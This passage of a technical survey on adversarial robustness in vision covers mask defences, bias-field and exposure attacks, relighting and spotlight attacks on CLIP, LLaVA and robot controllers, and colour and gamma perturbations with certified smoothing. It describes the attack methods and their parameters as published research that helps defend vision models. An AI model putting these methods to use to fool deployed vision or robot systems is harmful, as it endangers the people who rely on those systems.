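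The study also attacked the signs with real patches. With ordinary training, the ResNet-50 couldn't cope with masks, so the defence lowered its accuracy slightly, from 76.6% to 74.6%. Mask-aware training raised the defended accuracy to 85.7%. The attacker optimised these patches against the undefended classifier at one random position, so a better attack could lower that figure, but not below the certified accuracy on the same images.

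### Random masks against additive noise

*A Mask-Based Adversarial Defense Scheme* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) uses masks against additive noise. Such noise covers the whole image, so no single mask can remove it. The method, MAD, divides the image into square cells and blacks out each with a probability of 75%, both in training and in use. It classifies 20 randomly masked copies and takes a vote. The idea is that noise loses its effect when most of it is missing, while the object usually remains recognisable.

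On CIFAR-10, MAD had 82.7% clean accuracy, compared with 84.2% for the same VGG16 network with ordinary training. PGD with an L-infinity budget of 0.015, about half the usual 8/255, reduced the MAD-trained network's accuracy to 2.3% when the network was given the whole image. With masks and voting, accuracy on the same attacked images was 81.5%. Xu and colleagues attacked only images that the network had already classified correctly, which raises accuracy under attack. Under Carlini and Wagner's attack, MAD's accuracy was 91.3%, higher than its clean accuracy.

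Xu and colleagues call these attacks white-box, but the attacker computed the noise for the network without masks, and MAD added the masks afterwards. The attacks therefore did not take the defence into account, so 81.5% is not a robust accuracy for MAD as a whole.

An attacker who knew about the masks could average the gradient over many randomly masked copies at each PGD step to look for noise that works whichever cells remain. The attacker would not need to try every mask, because MAD uses only 20 samples to represent them all, and a similar number could give the attacker a usable gradient. Xu and colleagues argue that such attacks would be hard because the number of possible masks grows exponentially with the number of cells, but they leave the test to future work. Unlike PatchCleanser, MAD has no certified lower bound on its accuracy under such an attack.

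## Smooth brightness and exposure fields

A patch replaces a few pixels completely. Uneven lighting changes almost every pixel, but it changes neighbouring pixels by nearly the same factor. The altered image is

x′ = x · b

where b, the field, holds one positive factor for each pixel and varies slowly across the image. A lamp at one side of a room produces such a field, and so does a lens that darkens the corners of a photograph. In magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), an uneven magnetic field makes some tissue look brighter than identical tissue elsewhere. Specialists call this a bias field, and the same name is used for uneven radiation in X-ray images.

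### Why a free factor for every pixel looks like noise

If each pixel has its own factor, as in MultAV, the attacker follows the sign of the gradient at each pixel. That sign often differs between neighbours, so the attack brightens one pixel and darkens the next. In *Bias Field Poses a Threat to DNN-Based X-Ray Recognition*, Tian, Guo and colleagues (2020) tried this on chest X-rays by running an ordinary additive attack on the logarithm of the image. It fooled the classifier, but the field looked like noise rather than a real bias field. In *Adversarial Exposure Attack on Diabetic Retinopathy Imagery*, Cheng, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2020) got the same result when they tried to imitate camera exposure in photographs of the retina.

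The usual remedy is to let the attacker choose values only at a few control points and to interpolate between them. This makes the attack harder on the three-pixel classifier, where x = (0.5, 0.4, 0.6) and the score is 2.1 − 2x₁ + x₂ − 2x₃. With free factors, a ratio bound just above 1.117 was enough to change the label. If only the outer pixels are control points, and the middle pixel gets the factor halfway between theirs on a logarithmic scale, the attacker can no longer brighten both ends and darken the middle. The best remaining choice is to multiply all three pixels by r, which gives a score of 2.1 − 1.8r, so the bound must exceed 1.167 instead of 1.117.

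### Adversarial bias fields for cardiac MRI

Chen, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Realistic Adversarial Data Augmentation for MR Image Segmentation*, used smooth fields for training. Their network outlines the muscle of the heart's left ventricle in images of 128 by 128 pixels. The attacker controls a grid of 4 by 4 points, so it chooses 16 numbers instead of 16,384. For each training image, the method works as follows:

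1. It gives the 16 control points random starting values, which are logarithms of brightness factors.
2. It computes the gradient, with respect to these 16 values, of the distance between the network's outputs on the original and altered images. It then takes one step of length 1 in that direction.
3. It interpolates the 16 values to every pixel with a third-order B-spline, which makes each pixel's value a smoothly varying average of the nearby control points.
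4. It takes the exponential of every value, so that all the factors are positive.
5. It rescales the field so that every factor is within 0.3 of 1, that is, between 0.7 and 1.3.

The network then trains to give the same outline on both images. Like VAT, the method needs no labels, and it needs a random start because the gradient is zero for a flat field. One step is enough to produce a strong field. A step spread evenly over the 16 points changes each logarithm by 0.25, a factor of about 1.28.

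Chen and colleagues tested the method with labelled images from only one or three people. The scores are Dice coefficients, averaged over 20 test subjects and five choices of labelled subjects. Mixup trains on blends of two images. The methods in the last three rows also include random shifts, rotations, stretching and changes of overall brightness and contrast.

| Training | One labelled subject | Three labelled subjects |
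|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 0.293 | 0.544 |
| Random augmentation | 0.560 | 0.796 |
| Random augmentation and Mixup | 0.575 | 0.801 |
| Random augmentation and VAT | 0.570 | 0.811 |
| Random augmentation and adversarial bias fields | 0.650 | 0.826 |

Bias fields scored 0.08 higher than VAT with one labelled subject and 0.015 higher with three. Adding unlabelled images from 25 people raised the one-subject scores to 0.625 for VAT and 0.692 for bias fields. A method that uses two generative networks to learn its image changes reached 0.710.

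In a second experiment, the network trained only on healthy hearts and was tested mostly on patients. The average score was 0.841 with random augmentation, 0.833 with Mixup, 0.853 with VAT and 0.868 with adversarial bias fields. Compared with random augmentation, adversarial bias fields barely raised the score for healthy test subjects (0.911 to 0.912). The gains were largest for patients who had had a heart attack (0.805 to 0.847) and for those with an enlarged, weakened heart (0.831 to 0.871).

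Random bias fields scored 0.852 in this experiment, so they account for 0.011 of the 0.027 gain over random augmentation. The adversarial search accounts for the other 0.016. Part of the advantage over VAT comes from a term for mismatched outlines that Chen and colleagues added to the distance measure. Without that term, adversarial bias fields scored 0.859, only 0.006 above VAT.

These experiments measure how well the network generalises to new people, not how well it resists bias fields. Chen and colleagues ran a standard correction on all the images beforehand, which removes much of the natural bias field.

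### Smooth fields against X-ray classifiers

Tian and colleagues' attack uses a polynomial instead of a spline. The logarithm of the field is a polynomial of degree up to 10 in the pixel's horizontal and vertical position, with a few dozen coefficients. The attacker can also slightly bend the coordinate grid, which lets the field follow local features of the image. The attack penalises large coefficients and strong bending instead of bounding the ratio, and it stops after ten small gradient steps.

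The attack targeted three networks that classify chest X-rays as pneumonia or normal with about 88% accuracy. The table gives the attack's success rate on the network it was optimised for and on the other two. The last column gives the best result of five additive attacks on those other two, with noise of at most 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Network attacked | Success on that network | Success on the other two | Best additive attack on the other two |
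|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 38.7% | 7.6%, 14.1% | 1.1%, 0.2% |
| DenseNet121 | 34.5% | 7.8%, 6.0% | 2.5%, 1.3% |
| MobileNet | 33.5% | 20.1%, 19.0% | 0.7%, 0.2% |

Four of the five additive attacks fooled ResNet50 on every image, so the smooth field is much weaker when the attacker has a copy of the network. Tian and colleagues attribute this to the smoothness constraint. They do not give a success rate for their own attack without the constraint, so the exact size of its effect is unknown.

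The smooth field transfers better than the additive attacks, which the researchers attribute to its realism. But the additive attacks are a weak baseline here. In the retina study, additive noise of about the same size (32/255) fooled other networks on 7% to 63% of images.

A simpler explanation for the transfer is that all three networks are sensitive to broad changes in brightness. When Tian and colleagues removed the lowest powers from the polynomial, which produce the broadest changes, success on ResNet50 fell from 38.3% to 18.8% and transfer to DenseNet121 fell from 14.4% to 2.2%. Finer control over the bending made almost no difference, with success on ResNet50 at 38.0% for a 4 by 4 grid of points and 38.3% for a 16 by 16 grid.

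### Exposure in retinal photographs

Diabetic retinopathy is eye damage caused by diabetes, and classifiers grade it from 0 to 4 using photographs of the retina. These photographs are often unevenly exposed because the light has to enter and leave through the pupil.

Using a technique from photography, Cheng and colleagues make several brighter and darker copies of the image by multiplying it by different powers of two. They split each copy into a Laplacian pyramid, a stack of layers that runs from fine detail to the coarse overall picture. At each position in every layer, the attacker chooses how much each copy contributes, with weights that add up to 1. Adding the blended layers together gives the final image. Blending layer by layer suppresses the noise pattern, because the coarse layers can only change brightness over wide areas.

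A second version replaces each weight with a small convolution kernel, so that each output pixel also depends on its neighbours. These kernels can blur and sharpen the image as well as change its brightness. The table lists success rates for images optimised against ResNet50. The best additive attack on MobileNet was translation-invariant iterative FGSM, which smooths its gradients so that the noise transfers better.

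| Attack | ResNet50 | MobileNet | EfficientNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure weights, no pyramid | 100% | 45.2% | 45.7% |
| Exposure weights, 3 layers | 98.6% | 9.5% | 10.9% |
| Exposure weights, 5 layers | 94.6% | 8.6% | 10.7% |
| Convolution kernels, 3 layers | 99.6% | 84.6% | 81.8% |
| Translation-invariant iterative FGSM | 100% | 62.9% | 18.9% |

Making the exposure attack smooth barely reduced its success against ResNet50 but eliminated most of its transfer to other models. On X-rays, the smooth attack was weak against its own target but transferred comparatively well. The number of free parameters probably explains much of the difference. The X-ray attack has a few dozen coefficients and a bending grid, while the exposure attack has a weight for every position in every layer, enough to fit one particular network.

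The kernels restored the transfer but reduced image quality. Structural similarity to the original was at least 0.97 for the weights and at most about 0.7 for the kernels, which tended to overexpose the picture. A badly overexposed retinal image may no longer show the damage a doctor would look for. Both studies assessed realism with automatic quality scores and by eye, and neither reports asking doctors to diagnose the altered images.

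### Fixed patterns of light and dark

Jain, Dubey and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Uniform Illumination Attack for Fooling Convolutional Neural Networks*, dropped the optimisation. They wrote down 12 brightness patterns, such as a ramp from one side to the other, a bright circle and a set of stripes. The attacker adds one of them to the image:

x′ = x + k · pattern

The weight k ranges from −2.2 to 2.2, and negative values reverse the pattern. Because the pattern is added, dark areas change as much as bright ones, which would not happen under real lighting. The attack needs no access to the model.

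At k = −1.4, the four ramp-like patterns lowered a VGG16 network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about 9% of its original value. The two striped patterns lowered it by 66% and 51%, and the strongest circular pattern by 72%. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, the ramp-like patterns lowered a VGG16 network's accuracy by about 30%, and one of the striped patterns lowered it by 89%.

The ramps make large changes to brightness. By the published formula, the first one darkens one corner by 140 of 255 levels, yet it does little harm on CIFAR-10. The stripes alternately darken and brighten the picture by about 70 levels on average, creating hard edges across it. The strongest circular pattern darkens the centre, where the object usually is, by about 200 levels. Jain and colleagues consider the altered images recognisable but report no test with human viewers.

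Their retraining experiment gives some indirect evidence. They applied ten patterns to 80% of the training images, leaving out the two strongest circular ones. The retrained VGG16 kept about 95% of its original accuracy under the more harmful striped pattern, so those images still contain enough information to identify the object. Under the strongest circular pattern, it kept only about 53%. The training could have failed to generalise to a pattern it left out, or the pattern could remove the information needed to identify the object.

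### Relighting photographs to fool vision-language models

Since 2025, most work on adversarial lighting has targeted models that combine images and text. In *When Lighting Deceives*, Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025) introduced the Illumination Transformation Attack (ITA). The attacker places three lights in the picture, each with a position, an intensity I and a radius r, so there are only 12 numbers to choose. The brightness at a point z is a sum of three smooth bumps:

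F(z) = Σ Iᵢ · exp( −‖z − cᵢ‖² / 2rᵢ² ), where cᵢ is the position of light i

The attack passes F to IC-Light, a diffusion model that redraws the photograph under the new lighting, instead of multiplying the photograph by F. Liu and colleagues treat this model as a black box and search with CMA-ES, an evolution strategy. In each of 200 rounds, the search draws 20 lighting set-ups from a probability distribution, scores the relit images, and shifts the distribution towards the set-ups that scored best. The score rewards a low probability for the right label and penalises images that differ too much from the original in the features of a separate network. According to the supplement to *When Lighting Deceives*, the attack takes about 40 minutes of GPU time per image.

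The targets were four versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with text and can classify a photograph by choosing the best-matching label. The table gives accuracy on 300 photographs with 80 possible labels. The last column is for a different attack on the same photographs, which overlays a half-transparent triangle of coloured light covering at most about 5% of a square image. That attack comes from *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026).

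| Model | Original | ITA, random lights | ITA, optimised lights | Coloured triangle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | 97% | 71% | 46% | 29% |
| Meta-CLIP ViT-L/14 | 98% | 81% | 64% | 23% |
| EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14 | 98% | 93% | 84% | 36% |
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14 | 93% | 67% | 51% | 11% |

Random lights caused between a third and two thirds of the accuracy loss that optimised lights caused, which means much of the weakness appears even without an attacker. The attack optimised the images only against CLIP, but they also misled models that answer questions about pictures. LLaVA-1.5's rate of correct answers fell from 68% to 48% with optimised lights and to 59% with random ones.

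The main doubt is that IC-Light, a diffusion model, redraws the whole picture and can alter an object along with its lighting, so a label counted as wrong might be right for the new image. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o, another AI model, rate how natural the images looked on a four-point scale. For OpenCLIP, the rating fell from 3.65 for the originals to 2.56 with random lights and 2.11 with optimised ones. The researchers don't report checking whether people still recognised the original object.

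The triangle is a much stronger attack, particularly on EVA-CLIP, which smooth lighting barely affected. It has only nine parameters, but its edges are hard and the attacker can choose any colour, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of smoothness. Zhao and colleagues also reproduced it with a torch, a coloured plastic sheet and a paper cut-out, and fooled several models on video of real objects.

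Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Light as Deception*, come closer to isolating smoothness. Their attack, LightD, also uses IC-Light, and its light is a simple gradient between two colours. ChatGPT suggests the colours and the direction. The attacker first adjusts the colours by gradient steps, which keeps the light smooth, and then adjusts the light image pixel by pixel, without preserving that smoothness.

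On the original photographs, captions from the model BLIP2 scored 1.330 on CIDEr, which measures agreement with captions written by people. The score fell to 1.136 after adjusting only the colours, 0.868 after adjusting only the pixels of the light image and 0.811 after both. The colour adjustment, which is the smooth attack, thus lowered the score less than half as much as the pixel-level one. ChatGPT's suggestions for the starting colours made little difference, as random colours gave 0.829 instead of 0.811. The evidence that the images look natural is again an automatic quality score, which was better than for the originals in the attack on BLIP2 but clearly worse in the attack on BLIP.

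### Spotlights on robots

Relighting a scene with a real lamp avoids doubt about whether the image's content was redrawn. In *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026) aimed a coloured spotlight at the workspace of a robot arm controlled by SmolVLA, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. The attacker chooses the light's colour, intensity, height and beam angle by trial and error in a simulator, favouring lights that make the robot fail and move far from its normal path.

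On three sets of simulated tasks, SmolVLA succeeded in 81%, 89% and 58% of attempts under normal light. Random spotlights reduced these rates to 15%, 8% and 22%, and the optimised spotlight reduced them all to zero. *Shedding Light on VLN Robustness* (2026) similarly changes indoor lighting to attack robots that follow directions through a building.

Training on images with random changes of hue, saturation, brightness, contrast and sharpness raised success under the optimised spotlight to 79%, 93% and 47%. But the retrained model did just as well on greyscale images, which suggests that it had learned to ignore colour. When a real arm had to pick a red or a blue ball as instructed under normal light, the retrained model succeeded 48.8% of the time, compared with 78.8% for the original model.

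Watanabe and colleagues then kept the same random changes but left the hue alone. They call this adversarial training, although no attacker chooses the changes. With two instructions and 80 trials in each condition, the results on the real arm were:

| Training of SmolVLA | Normal light | Spotlight |
|---|---|---|
| No colour changes | 78.8% | 21.3% |
| All changes, including hue | 48.8% | 37.5% |
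| All changes except hue | 95.0% | 88.8% |

The method helped a second controller, π0.5, much less. Its success under normal light rose only from 47.5% to 51.3%, and it often picked the wrong colour regardless of training. For SmolVLA, the 88.8% shows that the spotlight left enough colour in the camera images to tell the balls apart, so the original model's failures were real errors. The studies of relit photographs leave that question open.

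## One colour or contrast function applied to every pixel

A spotlight changes a colour in one part of a scene and leaves the same colour alone elsewhere. The hue slider or contrast curve in a photo editor ignores position. It applies one function to every pixel, so pixels that start out equal stay equal. Laidlaw and Feizi (2019), in *Functional Adversarial Attacks*, turned this into a perturbation family:

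(x₁, …, xₙ) → ( f(x₁), …, f(xₙ) )

The attacker chooses one function f to apply to every pixel, instead of choosing a separate amount to add to each. Laidlaw and Feizi expect people to tolerate larger changes from such a function than from additive noise, because the function preserves edges and shading.

Keeping equal values equal is a weak restriction by itself. The three pixels in the earlier example, (0.5, 0.4, 0.6), all differ, so a function that may move each value by up to 0.1 can still produce (0.6, 0.3, 0.7), the same image as FGSM. For a stronger restriction, the function must also shift similar values by similar amounts. In the extreme case, it shifts every pixel by the same amount d. The score is then 0.3 − 3d, so d must exceed 0.1 to change the label, whereas additive noise needs only 0.06.

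### ReColorAdv and its colour grid

Laidlaw and Feizi's attack on colour images, ReColorAdv, treats each pixel as a point in a three-dimensional colour space. The main version uses CIELUV, which has one axis for lightness and two for hue and colourfulness, and in which distances roughly match the differences that people see. The attack works as follows:

1. It lays a grid of 16 × 32 × 32 points over the colour space. The attacker chooses a shift for each grid point, which says where that colour moves.
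2. A colour between grid points gets a weighted average of the shifts at the eight surrounding points (trilinear interpolation).
3. The attack clips every shift to at most 0.06 along each axis, on a scale from 0 to 1. An average can't exceed its largest member, so the limit holds for every colour in between.
4. It adds a smoothness penalty, 0.05 times the sum of ‖shift at j − shift at k‖₂ over all pairs of neighbouring grid points j and k.
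5. It runs 300 steps of PGD on the shifts, to make a wrong label overtake the right one while keeping the penalty low, and keeps the best step.

In a greyscale version of step 2, suppose the grid has points at 0.25 and 0.5, with shifts of 0.02 and 0.06. A value of 0.4 is 60% of the way from the first point to the second, so its shift is 0.044, and every pixel in the image with that value becomes 0.444.

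The grid has 16,384 points with three numbers each. That is 16 times as many numbers as additive noise has on a CIFAR-10 image, though most grid points are far from any colour in the picture. The grid therefore restricts the attacker less than one might expect, and much of the restriction comes from the smoothness penalty. Laidlaw and Feizi wanted a hard limit on smoothness but found it difficult to enforce. With a penalty, the attacker can use a rougher function if fooling the classifier requires it. The number of grid points also matters, because with a finer lightness axis the attack might turn the light parts of a white car green and the dark parts purple.

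### ReColorAdv against trained networks

Laidlaw and Feizi attacked ResNet-32 networks on CIFAR-10 with ReColorAdv, additive noise of up to 8/255, a spatial attack that moves pixels, and combinations of these attacks with all parameters optimised together. They apparently used a larger network for TRADES, a variant of adversarial training on additive noise.

| Training | Clean | Recolouring | Additive | Spatial | Recolouring + additive | All three |
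|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.2% | 3.0% | 0.0% | 0.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Recolouring | 88.7% | 45.8% | 5.7% | 3.6% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Additive | 84.8% | 50.6% | 30.6% | 16.0% | 8.9% | 2.2% |
| Recolouring + additive | 88.5% | 19.5% | 7.5% | 2.7% | 5.2% | 4.6% |
| All three | 88.9% | 17.2% | 7.3% | 3.5% | 5.5% | 3.6% |
| TRADES | 84.4% | 59.2% | 53.6% | 26.6% | 22.0% | 5.7% |

Training on recolouring raised accuracy under that attack from 3.0% to 45.8% but lowered clean accuracy by 3.5 points. Training on additive noise, with no recoloured images, gave slightly higher accuracy under the recolouring attack, at 50.6%. Laidlaw and Feizi point out that both attacks change pixel values without moving the pixels, unlike the spatial attack.

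They also report that the network trained on all three changes had 3.6% accuracy when attacked with all three, the lowest they knew of after adversarial training. This is partly due to poor training. The same network had only 17.2% accuracy under recolouring alone, far less than the network trained on recolouring, and a network that had never trained on spatial changes reached 4.6% against the triple attack. Half of every training batch was clean, and the attack used only 100 steps, which may not be enough for so many parameters at once.

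The number of attack steps also affects the scores. The recolouring-trained network scored 50.2% under 100 steps of ReColorAdv and 45.8% under 300, and more steps might lower its score further.

Converting every image to grey before classification fails as a defence against ReColorAdv. An ordinary network given only grey images had 88.3% accuracy on clean images and 4.1% under the attack. Much of the attack's strength apparently does not depend on hue, since the attacker can still change how light each colour is.

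Combining two attacks can also produce images that neither could produce alone. Suppose one attack can brighten or darken the whole three-pixel image by up to 10%, and another can add noise of up to 0.03. Brightening by 10% lowers the score from 0.3 to 0.12, and the noise alone lowers it to 0.15. Brightening first and then adding the noise lowers it to −0.03, which is classified as "dog". Laidlaw and Feizi prove that images only the combination can produce exist whenever the brightness limit ε₂ exceeds the noise limit ε₁ and some pixel is above ε₁/ε₂, here 0.3. Darkening can move that pixel further than noise could. Adding noise to one other pixel then means that the pixels are no longer all scaled by the same factor, so darkening alone could not have produced the image either.

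### Hue shifts and green skies

Hosseini and Poovendran had already attacked classifiers in 2018 with a much simpler function. It describes each colour by hue, saturation and value (roughly, brightness), and moves the first two by the same amount everywhere:

(h, s, v) → (h + δₕ, s + δₛ, v)

The 2018 attack has only two numbers to choose and, unlike ReColorAdv, no small limit on either. Laidlaw and Feizi object that earlier colour attacks like this one often produce unrealistic images, with green skies and purple fields of grass. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 2018 attack could reduce accuracy on CIFAR-10 to below 10%.

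A green sky is still recognisable as a sky, so the label hasn't changed. In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) tested whether people notice such changes. Paid volunteers each rated 50 real and 50 altered photographs from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). The attacks had to fool a ResNet-50 adversarially trained with additive noise of up to 4/255. The hue and saturation attack succeeded on 14.2% of the photographs. Its images scored an average of −1.06 from 74 volunteers, compared with 0.92 for real ones. The researchers would have accepted a gap of at most 0.2, but it was 1.98.

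Two newer attacks recolour regions of the picture separately. One succeeded on 30.8% of photographs and the other on 92.2%, but people rated both at about −1.7, so the extra power came with more visible changes. Automatic quality scores ranked the attacks in almost the opposite order to people and put the 92.2% attack first. This is a reason for caution about ReColorAdv, which was not in the study, because Laidlaw and Feizi call its changes imperceptible based on example images and an automatic distance measure.

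### Newer models under colour changes

Zimmerli and colleagues tested 36 models without an attacker, applying one random change to each ImageNet validation photograph. The change could rotate the hue by up to half the colour circle and multiply saturation and contrast by anything from 0.1 to 1.9. Brightness also varied widely. The table gives each model's error rate after the change, counting only photographs it had classified correctly before.

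| Model | Hue | Saturation | Contrast | Brightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 14.6% | 2.3% | 2.8% | 10.0% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 (OpenAI) | 27.5% | 7.6% | 9.4% | 20.8% |
| CLIP ViT-H/14 | 8.7% | 1.9% | 2.7% | 8.7% |
| SigLIP2-SO400 | 6.3% | 1.4% | 2.0% | 4.5% |
| SwinV2-L | 6.7% | 0.9% | 1.1% | 3.9% |
| DINOv2-G | 2.1% | 0.8% | 0.8% | 3.8% |

Hue changes did the most damage to most models, and saturation changes had little effect. Larger models seem to be less affected. The four DINOv2 models were trained on the same 142 million images, and their error from hue changes falls from 7.0% for the smallest to 2.1% for the largest.

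These figures don't measure robust accuracy, because an attacker could try a hundred hues on each photograph and keep the worst. The error under an optimised hue shift is therefore at least as high as these figures imply, and probably much higher.

The recent evidence on optimised changes comes from smaller networks. *TaFD* (Xie, He and Fang, 2026) tested ACE, an attack that optimises a colour change for the whole image, on CIFAR-100 networks trained to resist both colour changes and additive noise. One existing training method kept 25.5% accuracy under additive noise and 2.9% under ACE, while another kept 4.7% and 30.3%. The paper's own method, which predicts the kind of attack and then sends the image through a matching part of the network, kept 13.6% and 37.4%. The colour attacks have no explicit budget, only a step size and a number of steps, so the ACE figures are hard to compare with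 other results.

Xie and colleagues offer a reason for the trade-off. For small changes, the harm from additive noise grows with the length of the loss gradient. To ignore a colour change completely, a network needs a gradient at right angles to it. Suppose the useful direction for a task is (−2, 1, −2), which has length 3, as in the three-pixel classifier. Removing the part that responds to uniform brightness leaves (−1, 2, −1), with length 2.45. To respond as strongly to the useful direction as before, the network needs a gradient 22% longer than the original, which makes it 22% more sensitive to L2 noise. The proof covers only complete indifference to colour and very small changes, so it shows that the trade-off exists but not how large it is in practice. In Laidlaw and Feizi's experiments, additive training helped a great deal against recolouring.

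The robot controller that Watanabe and colleagues trained on random changes to everything except hue needed a wide range of those changes to resist the spotlight. Its success rate under the spotlight fell from 88.8% to 45.0% when they narrowed the ranges for brightness and saturation, and to 60.0% when they left brightness unchanged. None of these versions picked up the wrong colour of ball under normal light, so leaving hue alone was enough to preserve the controller's ability to tell colours apart.

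### Gamma correction

Photo software often adjusts brightness by gamma correction, which raises every pixel value to the same power:

G_γ(x) = x^γ, with pixel values from 0 to 1

Black and white stay fixed. A γ above 1 darkens everything between them and a γ below 1 brightens it. Applying the function twice multiplies the exponents:

G_β( G_γ(x) ) = (x^γ)^β = x^(γβ)

The three-pixel classifier is easy to certify exactly under gamma correction, which has only one parameter. Its score, 2.1 − 2 · 0.5^γ + 0.4^γ − 2 · 0.6^γ, rises steadily with γ and reaches zero at about γ = 0.70, so the label stays "cat" for every larger γ. A deep network has no such simple formula, and testing it at a thousand values of γ does not certify it, because the label might still change between two of them.

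### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gets around this by certifying the vote over noisy copies instead of the network itself. In the usual version, the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ. Suppose the top label has a probability of at least p_A and every other label at most p_B. Additive noise with an L2 length below r then cannot change the vote, where Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give r as:

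r = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For σ = 0.25, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, r is 0.32. The attacker's noise shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies without changing its shape. If the shift is small enough, the old and new clouds overlap so much that the top label remains the most common, however the network classifies copies outside the overlap.

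The same reasoning works for a parameter whose values add when one change follows another. Exponents multiply, so their logarithms add. A defender can therefore draw log β from a Gaussian distribution for each copy, apply G_β and take the vote. The certified interval of exponents is then symmetric around 1 on a log scale, for example from 1/1.5 to 1.5.

Muravev and Petiushko (2021), in *Certified Robustness via Randomized Smoothing over Multiplicative Parameters of Input Transformations*, skip the logarithm and draw β itself from a Rayleigh distribution. This allows only positive values and is lopsided. They set its scale so that the median is 1, which leaves the image unchanged. The probability of drawing a value of at most z is then:

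F(z) = 1 − 2^(−z²)

Their theorem says that the vote stays the same for every γ strictly between γ₁ and γ₂, the solutions of:

F( F⁻¹(p_B)/γ₁ ) + F( F⁻¹(1 − p_A)/γ₁ ) = 1

F( F⁻¹(p_A)/γ₂ ) + F( F⁻¹(1 − p_B)/γ₂ ) = 1

If one knows only p_A, the other labels can share at most the remainder, so p_B = 1 − p_A. The two terms in each equation are now equal, and each must be ½. F equals ½ only at the median, which is 1, so:

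γ₁ = F⁻¹(1 − p_A) = √( log₂(1/p_A) )

γ₂ = F⁻¹(p_A) = √( log₂(1/(1 − p_A)) )

For p_A = 0.9, γ₁ is √0.152 = 0.39 and γ₂ is √3.32 = 1.82, which are the 10th and 90th percentiles of the random exponent. Exponents between these values map a mid-grey pixel of 0.5 to values from 0.28 to 0.76.

The proof considers the worst network consistent with p_A. An attacker with γ above 1 turns every random exponent β into γβ, which moves probability from low exponents to high ones. The worst network for this attack is right on the lowest 90% of exponents, up to 1.82, and wrong above that. After the attack it is right when γβ is at most 1.82, which has a probability above ½ as long as γ is below 1.82. For γ below 1, the worst network is right on the highest 90% of exponents, which gives the lower limit on γ.

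The defender has to estimate p_A from a sample, using a lower bound that is wrong at most 0.1% of the time, and the classifier declines to answer if the bound is ½ or less. The sample size limits how wide the certified interval can be. Even if all of 1,000 copies get the same label, the bound is only 0.993 and the interval runs from 0.10 to 2.68. A ResNet-50 trained on gamma-corrected images classified 63% of ImageNet test images correctly with a certificate this wide. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-20 reached 81% for the interval from 0.154 to 2.44.

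Smoothing made the CIFAR-10 network's robustness provable but did not noticeably increase it. The same network without the vote, trained on the same gamma-corrected images, was almost as robust when tested with a search over γ in small steps.

Muravev and Petiushko also compared the Rayleigh distribution with Gaussian, Laplace and uniform smoothing of log β, using a ResNet-110 on 500 CIFAR-10 images. Rayleigh smoothing had the highest certified accuracy for small γ, where images become brighter, but not for large γ. This is because of the distribution's shape. At p_A = 0.9, its certified range for γ runs from 0.39 to 1.82, while a Gaussian with the same upper end reaches down only to 0.55. A wider Gaussian would reach 0.39, but the network would then have to classify more extreme copies, and p_A may fall. The Rayleigh distribution can't be widened in this way, because setting its median to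 1 also fixes its width.

Drawing 1/β instead of β moved the advantage to large γ but gave weaker certificates there. Large exponents destroy more of the picture. At γ = 10 a mid-grey pixel drops from 0.5 to 0.001, almost black, while at γ = 0.1 it rises only to 0.93. Darkened images end up closer together and harder to tell apart.

### What rounding does to the proof

All of this assumes that the attacker's image keeps its exact values, but an ordinary image file rounds each value to one of 256 steps. Suppose the attacker squares the values (γ = 2) and saves the file. A pixel at step 20 should become 1.57 and is saved as 2. If the defender then draws β = 0.5, the exponents multiply to 1 and the pixel should return to 20, but it comes back as 22.6. Steps 0 to 11 all round to 0, and no later exponent can separate them.

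The theorem requires G_β(G_γ(x)) to equal G_γβ(x) exactly. The copies that the defender makes from an attacked image are then identical to copies of the original with different exponents, so the proof can reuse the votes already known for those copies. Rounding makes the images slightly different, and the proof doesn't guarantee how the network will classify them.

Muravev and Petiushko account for rounding by smoothing twice. They estimate that rounding moves an image by at most 0.22 in L2 norm in 90% of cases when γ is between 0.71 and 1.33. For each random exponent, they classify many copies of the image with added Gaussian noise, so that the vote over those copies withstands a shift of that size. The table shows certified accuracy on CIFAR-10.

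| Setting | Interval for γ | Random exponents | Allowed error α | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact values | 0.154 to 2.44 | 1,000 | 0.001 | 81% |
| 8-bit values | 0.71 to 1.33 | 40 | 0.001 | 13% |
| 8-bit values | 0.71 to 1.33 | 40 | 0.01 | 20% |
| 8-bit values | 0.86 to 1.15 | 20 | 0.001 | 18% |
| 8-bit values | 0.86 to 1.15 | 40 | 0.01 | 33% |

The real drop is larger than from 81% to 13%, because the 8-bit intervals are much narrower. Part of it comes from the noise, which makes the images harder to classify. Another part comes from having too few samples. Each exponent now needs 50 noisy copies, so the defender has the compute for only 40 exponents. Even if all 40 agree, the lower bound on p_A is 0.84. Subtracting 0.11 for possible failures of the rounding estimate and the inner vote leaves 0.73, and the interval from 0.71 to 1.33 requires about 0.71. If one exponent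 disagrees, the method can no longer certify that interval. More computing power would recover some of the loss, but not the part due to noise.

### Do certificates make a model secure?

Cullen and colleagues argue that certified robustness does not yet make a model secure. A certificate shows that a prediction is stable, not that it is right. A classifier that gives every image the same label has a certificate for all of them. An image that someone has already altered can have one too, and the user who receives it has no original for comparison. Attackers can also use certificates to rule out places to look for adversarial examples, which can speed up the search elsewhere. Each certificate covers only the changes it was computed for, so one for gamma correction between 0.39 and 1.82 gives no protection against a hue shift or a sticker. Cullen and colleagues worry that the word "guarantee"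 will lead users to drop other precautions.

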